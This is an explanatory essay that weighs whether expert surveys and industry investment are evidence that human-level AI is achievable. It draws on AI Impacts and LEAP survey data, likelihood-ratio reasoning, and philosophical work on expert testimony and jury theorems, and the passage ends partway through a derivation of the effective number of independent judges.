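# Expert Belief and Research Investment as Evidence That Advanced AI Is Achievable

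## What is the argument from experts and investment?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The ambition is as old as the field. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. For a long time, though, few researchers worked towards this directly. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that most of the field had turned to specific scientific and engineering problems and treated general AI as only a long-term guiding idea, and that only a small minority pursued it as a technical aim. AGI is now the stated mission of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research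 organisation RAND, puts the yearly spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion.

Many people take this shift as evidence about the technology itself. Many AI experts believe that advanced AI is achievable, and researchers stake their careers on that belief, while firms and investors stake capital. People with that much to lose have a reason to look for obstacles first. If human-level AI were impossible, some of them would probably have found out why, and fewer would have carried on. According to this argument, the belief and the stakes therefore make it more likely that people can build advanced AI.

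The argument assumes only that experts, though fallible, would be less willing to bet on advanced AI if it were unachievable. Much of the dispute is about this assumption, because people can have other reasons to bet. A company might spend heavily on a goal it doubts because it fears that a rival will get there first, or because the same data centres earn money from lesser products.

### What "achievable" can mean

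A person who calls advanced AI achievable may mean that it is possible in principle, that it will exist by a certain date, or that current methods will produce it. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept the first and reject the last without contradiction.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. "Eventually, machines will surpass human intelligence," he said in a talk that The Next Web (2024) reported. In an interview, Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he allowed that human-level intelligence could come within the decade, with luck. But most current investment goes into large language models (LLMs), systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text, and LeCun thinks that they will not reach human-level intelligence. At a lecture that Brown University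 (2026) reported, he described an industry in which hundreds of billions of dollars depend on LLMs reaching that level, and called the idea "complete BS". One of his reasons is that text contains too little data. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* gives his estimate that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in the first four years of life. He concludes that training on text alone cannot be enough.

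LeCun has raised money based on this view. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. It is building "world models", systems that learn from cameras and other sensors to predict the results of their actions. The investment is weak evidence that human-level AI is possible in principle, because AMI Labs also plans products for industrial process control, wearable devices and health care, and its backers could profit even if no one ever builds a machine that matches people. It is also evidence against the view that current methods are enough, since LeCun argued to investors that LLMs need replacing.

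A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a separate claim from the claim that it is achievable. In late November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised the odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. If 2029 arrives without AGI, his forecast will look worse, but the case that AGI is possible in principle will be barely weaker. Other people are confident that advanced AI will arrive but indifferent to how. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that machines were more certain to transform human life than any account of how they would do so was to be right.

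Evidence that AGI will arrive by 2035, or that LLMs will lead to it, is also evidence that AGI is possible in principle, because anything that will exist must be possible. Reasons to doubt a particular date or method do not necessarily count against that possibility.

### Why the definition changes the answer

"AGI", like "achievable", needs a careful definition. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In surveys, researchers usually answer questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Although the two terms sound similar,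 the median dates researchers gave for them in one large survey were 69 years apart.

On some definitions, AGI already exists. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article by George Musser, describes the range of definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended variety of tasks that nobody had trained them to do. They did many of those tasks badly, but on this view generality is separate from skill. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, replies that a truly intelligent system would be compact and would learn from far less reading than a person does, which no present system can do.

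Executives use the term "AGI" most loosely. Early in 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Huang's "yes" and Bach's "not yet" can both be correct, so a count of experts who say "yes" is of little use unless we know what each of them means by AGI.

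The proposition to test is therefore that people can, before the end of this century, build AI that does nearly all intellectual work at human level. The deadline is generous, and any method counts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a system's first existence, probably inside the company that made it, from its wide use and its economic effects. The proposition concerns only whether such a system can exist. It need not be cheap or have a body.

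It does not have to be conscious either. The philosopher John Searle argued from 1980 onwards that running the right program is not enough to give a computer a mind, and Fisher and Severini class this as the most direct objection to non-biological intelligence. The objection is about what goes on inside the machine, but a system that did the work of lawyers, economists and mathematicians as well as they do would satisfy the proposition whether or not it understood anything.

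As of December 2026, AI systems do some intellectual work at the highest human level. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It is still unclear whether AI will be able to do nearly all intellectual work, and do it without human direction. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies.

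### How evidence changes the odds

To say how much expert belief is worth, one needs a way of turning evidence into a change of probability. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It multiplies the odds on the claim:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that someone begins with even odds, 1 to 1, that people can build human-level AI this century. Suppose also that belief and investment on the present scale would appear with a probability of 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. The odds become 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. (The inputs are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

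The result depends largely on the 20% figure. A critic who thinks that firms would invest heavily in AI whether or not AGI was possible might raise it to 50%. The ratio then drops to 1.2 and the probability to about 55%, so the evidence hardly changes the believer's view. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how surprising the investment would be if AGI were impossible, not just on its size.

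The starting odds matter just as much. People often choose them by finding a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from, and using its base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a given way. If ten of forty comparable research efforts had reached their goal, the base rate would be 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A likelihood ratio of 3 would then raise the probability to 50%, compared with 75% for the person who began at even odds.

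There are two difficulties with this. The first is choosing the class. AGI could belong with large research programmes, technologies that specialists thought feasible, or earlier promises about AI, and these may well have different base rates. Sarma and colleagues consider AGI so unprecedented that historical analogies are of limited value. That is a good reason for modest confidence in any one base rate, but an estimate still has to start somewhere, and a starting point based on no cases is usually worse. The second difficulty is double counting. If every effort in the class had the backing of experts and investors, the base rate already reflects that backing, and multiplying by a ratio for expert belief would count it again. Treating belief and investment as separate evidence is also double counting if investors took their views from the researchers.

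### Who uses the argument, and who rejects it

Versions of the argument appear in politics as well as in research. In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement in which prominent AI researchers warned that the technology could lead to human extinction. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and that the world had to take them seriously. Guterres was arguing about danger, but a warning about very advanced AI has force only if somebody can build it. Fisher and Severini also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI. Bostrom relied on expert surveys, rather than the older arguments from exponential curves, to conclude that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Sarma and colleagues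 describe capital investment as informed bets by actors with "skin in the game". They warn, however, that the firms spending the most often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending does not independently confirm the forecasts.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, agrees that society has bet about a trillion dollars but denies that the bet is an informed one. R&D World quotes him calling large language models "deeply flawed imitators" whose fluency leads people to credit them with abilities they lack. If he is right, the investment is weaker evidence that current methods will soon produce AGI, but the case for AGI within a century is largely unaffected.

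Fisher and Severini themselves doubt that AI researchers have the relevant expertise, because nobody has studied an AGI and understanding present systems does not let a researcher know what a future one will be like. They argue that forecasts of transformation rest on beliefs about history and technological change, on which computer scientists have no special authority. Some economists respond to this kind of uncertainty by limiting how far ahead they forecast. Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited an estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years. Fisher and Severini's objection seems strongest against dated forecasts and claims about social effects. It is weaker against the claim only that advanced AI is achievable, since people who build AI systems are well placed to notice obstacles.

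*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection. It names six traps that talk of AGI sets for the field. The first is the "illusion of consensus", in which people appear to share a goal because they share a term, but disagree about what the goal is. The paper is about which aims researchers should pursue, and does not try to show that machines cannot match people. But it weakens the argument from experts, which depends on counting how many experts agree. Guterres's speech is an example. As Fisher and Severini observe, it presented the warning as the uniform assessment of experts and left out deep divisions among them.

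Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether defining the term better would help. They credit researchers at Google DeepMind with a serious attempt, a scale that grades systems separately on performance and on the range of tasks they cover. But they argue that the term's cultural significance feeds hype however carefully anyone defines it. They may be right about the field's choice of goals, but a better definition helps more than they allow when weighing expert opinion, because a survey can include the definition in the question and because some definitions imply others. A researcher who expects HLMI, with machines better and cheaper at every task, must also expect the weaker milestone in OpenAI's charter. Someone who says yes with Huang's billion-dollar app in mind has not yet given an opinion on the proposition.

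## What do AI researchers believe?

People who survey AI researchers usually define the machine they are asking about, but they nearly always ask when it will exist and seldom whether anyone can build it. The main evidence of whether researchers think it is possible is therefore the number of respondents who answer "never" and the probability that the rest give to dates within this century.

### Early surveys and the answer "never"

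In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: people at a conference on the theory of AI, people at a conference on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the field's 100 most-cited authors. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than the "every task" standard of later surveys. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

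Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year by which the machine would have a 50% or 90% chance of existing. For the 50% chance, 4.1% ticked "never", and for the 90% chance, 16.5% did. Those who ticked it only for the 90% chance may well expect the machine without being sure of it, so about one respondent in 25 thought it would probably never exist. The true share among AI researchers was probably higher, since few people who think AGI is impossible would spend several days at a conference about it.

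In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they expected superintelligence. He defined this as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The AAAI elects only a few distinguished researchers as fellows each year, and 80 of them replied. A quarter said "never". The other three-quarters expected superintelligence eventually, 67.5% in more than 25 years and 7.5% in 10 to 25 years. The share who said "never" is six times Müller and Bostrom's 4.1%, but a researcher can doubt superintelligence and still expect machines to match ordinary professionals.

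### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, which questioned authors at leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts tells respondents to exclude tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. It also tells them to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so they should estimate when people could build such machines, even if nobody wanted to use them.

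*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) describes the survey round of October 2023. Grace and colleagues looked for the address of everyone who had published at any of six leading venues in 2022. They found 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Each respondent to the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave three pairs of a year and the probability of HLMI by that year. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average probability of HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. They entered "never" as 100 million years, so researchers who thought HLMI impossible lowered the average probability.

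The year 2047 comes from the average curve, and individual forecasts varied widely on both sides of it. Researchers were no closer to agreement in 2023 than in 2022, but the average was more precise because the sample was almost four times as large.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
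| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates given here for that round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts received 2,052 answers and removed those from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The answers were collected in December 2024, so even the newest round is two years old.

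The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. In a separate 2019 survey of 524 authors, Baobao Zhang and colleagues also got 2060, for machines better than the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. The largest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two venues to six in that time, but the 2023 respondents from the two original venues gave similar answers to the other respondents, so the new sample does not explain the change.

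Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI 14 years sooner than those surveyed in 2016, yet they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks included in both surveys. If respondents had based their HLMI dates on their forecasts for specific tasks, both sets of dates should have moved in the same direction. It seems more likely that many relied on a general impression of how fast the field is progressing.

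### Tasks and occupations

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked 774 respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations instead of tasks, compared with 1,714 asked about HLMI. The average forecast reached a 50% chance of FAOL in 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. The two forecasts make little sense together, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so FAOL should come at about the same time as HLMI or before it.

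Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. But the FAOL and HLMI questions both instructed respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed. Respondents also answered the FAOL question only after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thinking of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has just read the phrase "every task", but it is hard to say whether that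 is enough to add seventy years.

The gap matters a good deal in judging whether people can build AI before 2100 that does nearly all intellectual work. In 2023, the average researcher gave better than even odds of meeting a stricter standard than this by the middle of the century when asked about HLMI, but less than even odds of meeting it by 2100 when asked about FAOL. In the 2024 round, the date for even odds on FAOL moved to 2098.

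Both standards are harder to meet than the proposition, because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people. A researcher who thinks robots will struggle with surgery or house wiring until 2120 can still expect a machine to do the work of lawyers and economists by 2060. So researchers' confidence in the proposition should be higher than either set of answers implies, but the surveys don't measure how much higher.

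### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting the respondents into two halves. They asked one half how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers describe how the probability of HLMI changes over time, so the two halves should have produced roughly the same date.

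In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended on how the question was worded. Some researchers were given fixed probabilities and asked to name years, and their average forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in about 2040. Others were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their average forecast took 34 years to reach 50%, in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The two groups therefore disagreed about whether HLMI was more likely than not by 2043. Researchers were assigned a version at random, so the difference must come from the wording. Grace and colleagues also found later dates with fixed years in 2016 and 2022.

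Many respondents, then, probably have no settled forecast and construct one to fit the question, which is a reason not to treat 2047 or 2042 as very precise. The trend over time is more trustworthy because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical from round to round. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

Grace and colleagues derived a third estimate indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years of the combined HLMI forecast than to the 93 years of the FAOL forecast. This is some reason to think that the HLMI answers are nearer to what researchers see in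 their daily work, but the projection assumes that progress continues at a constant rate and that researchers can judge how far away the goal is.

### Who answered

Only 15% of the people invited to AI Impacts' survey took part, and they may not be representative. Enthusiasts might have answered while sceptics ignored the invitation. But low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. An analysis that Grace and colleagues cite suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the 15% with the 4% that O'Donovan and colleagues got in a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025.

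AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part in its survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts offered everyone $50 after a trial showed that offering payment drew substantially more replies, and it sent at least four reminders. 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and some of them may have disliked what they saw.

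Grace and colleagues also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and people who worked in industry were 61% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on predicted HLMI dates. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply. Correcting for this would make the average date slightly earlier.

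The shortage of people from industry is harder to dismiss, and it may be getting worse because, as Portfolio reports, the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Many of the missing researchers work with the strongest systems before anyone else sees them. They may know more than the academics who replied, but they also have more to gain from optimism. Their absence probably makes the average forecast date later than it would be in a full sample of the field.

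The survey also asked how much thought respondents had previously given to when HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% said "a great deal". Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that people with a cause to promote did not dominate the sample, which seems right. But the figure also weakens the results, because the argument from expert belief assumes that experts have looked hard for obstacles, and most of these respondents had never made a special study of the question. They do know the obstacles in their own areas, so their general sense that nothing rules out HLMI still deserves some weight, though their predicted dates deserve less.

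### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025 AAAI, whose fellows Etzioni had polled, published a report on the future of AI research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* says that the society's president, Francesca Rossi, brought together 24 experienced researchers to examine 17 topics, and that 475 people answered an accompanying survey. Of the respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current approaches" would produce AGI.

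This result is about whether current methods can achieve AGI. A person could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2040, after one or two new ideas. Fortune (2025) reported the figure as support for Yann LeCun, whose doubts are also about method. The panel's complaints were also about current systems, which it said plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory of past episodes that people have. Researchers might solve each of these problems.

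The term "current approaches" is also ambiguous. If a company adds a lasting memory to a language model and the result reaches human level, researchers will disagree about whether that was scaling or the missing breakthrough. So the 76% may include people who expect a small addition to be enough as well as people who, like LeCun, want to start again from a different design. The survey also predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and some respondents might answer differently today.

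### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a standing panel instead of drawing a new sample each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the project (LEAP), covers 339 experts who answer questions every month. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, so they are a broader group than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

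The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. The question was part of Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

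This survey result most directly addresses the proposition, because the deadline is the same, the work is non-physical, and panelists gave a probability directly. The standard is slightly stricter than the proposition's because of the 90th percentile and the cost limit, so the experts' confidence that people can build the AI the proposition describes may be somewhat above 80%. However, they were predicting their colleagues' verdict, and some may have expected the panel to declare AGI too early.

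The panelists also estimated when the panel would agree, assuming it does so before 2100. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. These estimates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These combined figures are rough, because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

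The institute has since published Wave 9 (May and June) in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI (2026)* and Wave 10 (June and July) in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Neither gives a new date for AGI, so the Wave 8 answers are the panel's most recent on the subject. They predate the run of AI proofs in mathematics in the autumn of 2026.

Survey results can easily change meaning when they are reported, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI would, among other things, compress years of research into days or weeks. The experts' average answer for that scenario was 23%, which the institute's first white paper reported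 as a 23% chance that it would happen by 2030.

A forecast of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" is different from a probability of rapid progress. Two panelists could forecast the same share even if one thought rapid progress two and a half times as likely as the other did. For example, one panelist might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 50% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. Her best estimate of the share would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20%, which is 23%. Another might give rapid progress a 25% chance and trust the panel more, expecting 80% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 4% if it does not. His estimate would be 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, which is also 23%.

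The Forecasting Research Institute asked in this way because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. After readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, the institute corrected both the white paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected result is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't fix the answers themselves, since some panelists probably gave the probability of the scenario itself, and at least one has admitted to doing so. The AGI question in Wave 8 largely avoids this problem. It also refers to the panel's opinion, but panelists had to give the probability of a majority, which is a single event.

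### Possibility, date and method

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. The poll covered all three senses of "achievable". AGI here meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Only four researchers (3.9%) thought it impossible, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Another 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% were confident that they were. On timing, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

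A poll of 103 people is too small for its exact percentages to matter much, but the larger surveys show the same pattern. Very few AI researchers think human-level AI is impossible. This was true in 2013, when machines could do far less, and it has held across quite different samples and definitions. A smaller majority seems to expect human-level AI before 2100, although the FAOL answers are an exception. This agreement deserves more weight if the researchers reached it independently.

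In both polls that covered current techniques, most researchers doubted that these are sufficient for advanced AI. The doubt was weaker in the later poll, but the polls used different samples and wording, so researchers may not have changed their minds.

Experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, and the heads of AI companies expect it much sooner than the typical researcher does. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at Davos that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that the world is already beginning to move past human-level AGI. A few months after Amodei's remarks, the median LEAP expert still put AGI around the middle of the century. Researchers' dates also differ so widely from one another that many must be wrong by decades.

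## When is agreement among experts evidence?

People learn most of what they know from other people, and philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. Someone without training usually cannot check an expert's reasons, so the philosopher John Hardwig concluded that laypeople have to trust experts blindly. Goldman (2001) disagreed in *Experts*, arguing that people who cannot judge the subject may still be able to judge the experts.

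### Choosing between experts

Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice can look at five things: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts judge their competence (including judgments reflected in their degrees and posts), whether either has an interest in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

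The experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because they usually rest on technical claims that she cannot check. She can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves them unanswered. Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the best guide, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only a specialist can assess today. Few people could work out now whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

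AI experts contradict each other on when AGI will arrive and by what method, so a layperson is in the novice's position. Yann LeCun thinks that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, while Shane Legg thinks that AGI may well arrive by 2028. A layperson can hardly choose between them by their credentials. Both also have a stake in the answer, since LeCun's company is developing an alternative to these models and Legg's employer builds them. The layperson therefore has to judge them by their arguments and track records.

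Whether people can build AGI at all is a different kind of question, because nearly all the experts agree on the answer. Here the layperson has to rely mostly on how many experts agree, which Goldman is wary of doing.

### When another believer adds weight

Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right, so are a thousand followers, but they are no better evidence than the guru alone. Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe that people can build AGI. Their combined evidence is:

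ratio for X and Y = ratio for X alone × (chance that Y agrees with X if X is right ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if X is wrong)

If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so both chances are 100%, the fraction is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases.

Expert Y's agreement with expert X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that X's belief alone has a likelihood ratio of 2, and that Y checks X's reasoning and agrees 90% of the time when X is right but 60% of the time when X is wrong. Y's agreement then has a ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, and multiplying the two gives a combined ratio of 3. Y can become more likely to agree when X is right by running a separate experiment or by looking for flaws in X's reasoning that X missed.

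Some AI researchers have probably checked for themselves whether human-level AI is achievable, while others follow someone else's view, and surveys record the same answer from both. A computer vision specialist who has trained models for ten years and watched them improve has some independent grounds for expecting human-level AI. A colleague who expects it because the head of a famous laboratory does would add no further evidence.

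### When knowledge explains a consensus

Goldman wrote mainly about experts who disagree. Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that agreement among experts is a good reason to believe something when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Experts can also agree by luck, through a shared mistake, or because agreement is convenient. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about what dose was safe, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves.

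Miller gives three conditions, each a matter of degree, that make knowledge the most likely explanation for agreement among experts. The experts must mean the same thing and share standards of evidence ("social calibration"). Their view must rest on several different lines of evidence that seem to agree ("apparent consilience"). The experts must also be socially diverse, with different backgrounds and sources of funding.

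He defends the diversity condition with a thought experiment in which scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, and both population studies and chemical analysis seem to support them. If we then learn that tobacco companies paid for all the research, the agreement is no longer much of a reason to believe the conclusion, even though the studies themselves have not changed.

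A consensus can still be wrong when the people who share it have diverse motives. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the usual cause was a bacterium. Miller lists several unrelated reasons for the mistake. A prominent scientist had published an influential paper that seemed to rule out bacteria, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had more to gain from antacids that patients took for years than from a single course of antibiotics. The same could happen with AI, since people who want to sell AGI and people who want to stop it both have reasons to say it is coming.

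Of Miller's conditions, AI researchers meet shared meaning poorly when they talk about "AGI" without defining it, and better in surveys that supply a definition. But Miller agrees with the philosopher Steve Fuller that agreement in a poll is typically "accidental", because each person may understand the question differently and a change of wording can change the result. Different wording did change the forecast dates in AI Impacts' survey. The belief that human-level AI is possible seems more robust, since it has held up across surveys with quite different samples and definitions.

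The large change in forecast dates between 2022 and 2023 was probably a response to ChatGPT. If so, thousands of researchers were reacting to the same event, which is much weaker evidence than thousands of separate discoveries. But the belief that human-level AI is possible was already common ten years earlier, so it must have other grounds.

Miller also thinks that Goldman's test is too strict on groups that debate. Experts who spend a week debating a question are no longer independent, yet their final view is usually better than the one each would have reached alone. Goldman can accept much of this, because on his account a person who criticises a colleague's reasons before agreeing is partly independent. But this defence gives little support to the AI surveys. Few respondents in 2023 had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, so most cannot have debated it at length.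 They share journals, conferences and news, which makes their errors similar, and they have not had the long debate that might have corrected those errors.

### The jury theorem

The best-known mathematical case for trusting large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group that votes on a question with two possible answers. If the members' votes are independent and each member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, then the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

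If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98%. With thousands of voters, the majority would almost never be wrong, which is a good reason to doubt the assumptions.

The weak assumption is that voters are independent. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they have read the same misleading report or learned the same faulty method. Dietrich and List's *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* points out that the members of many expert panels all work from one body of evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this evidence is misleading, and that each member is right 70% of the time if the evidence is good and 30% of the time if it is misleading. A very large panel's majority will almost always be right when the evidence is good and almost always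 wrong when it is misleading, so it will be right at most about 90% of the time. Adding members can't raise that limit, because it only reduces the effect of individual errors and they would all still rely on the same evidence.

The theorem usually still doesn't apply if we hold the shared evidence fixed and assume that people's judgments are independent given that evidence. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* explains that fixing the shared circumstances makes independence plausible, but the theorem also requires people to be right more often than wrong in every case. Some circumstances are misleading, and in those people are wrong more often than right. The encyclopedia rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible and defends the milder claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones.

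### The effective number of independent judges

When experts give numbers instead of votes, there is a simple way to measure how much correlation costs. Suppose that n judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error has an average of zero and a variance (the average squared error) of σ², and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the average estimate has one term for each judge and one for each ordered pair of judges:

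variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) ÷ n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If the judges were fully independent, r would be zero and the average of m judges would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

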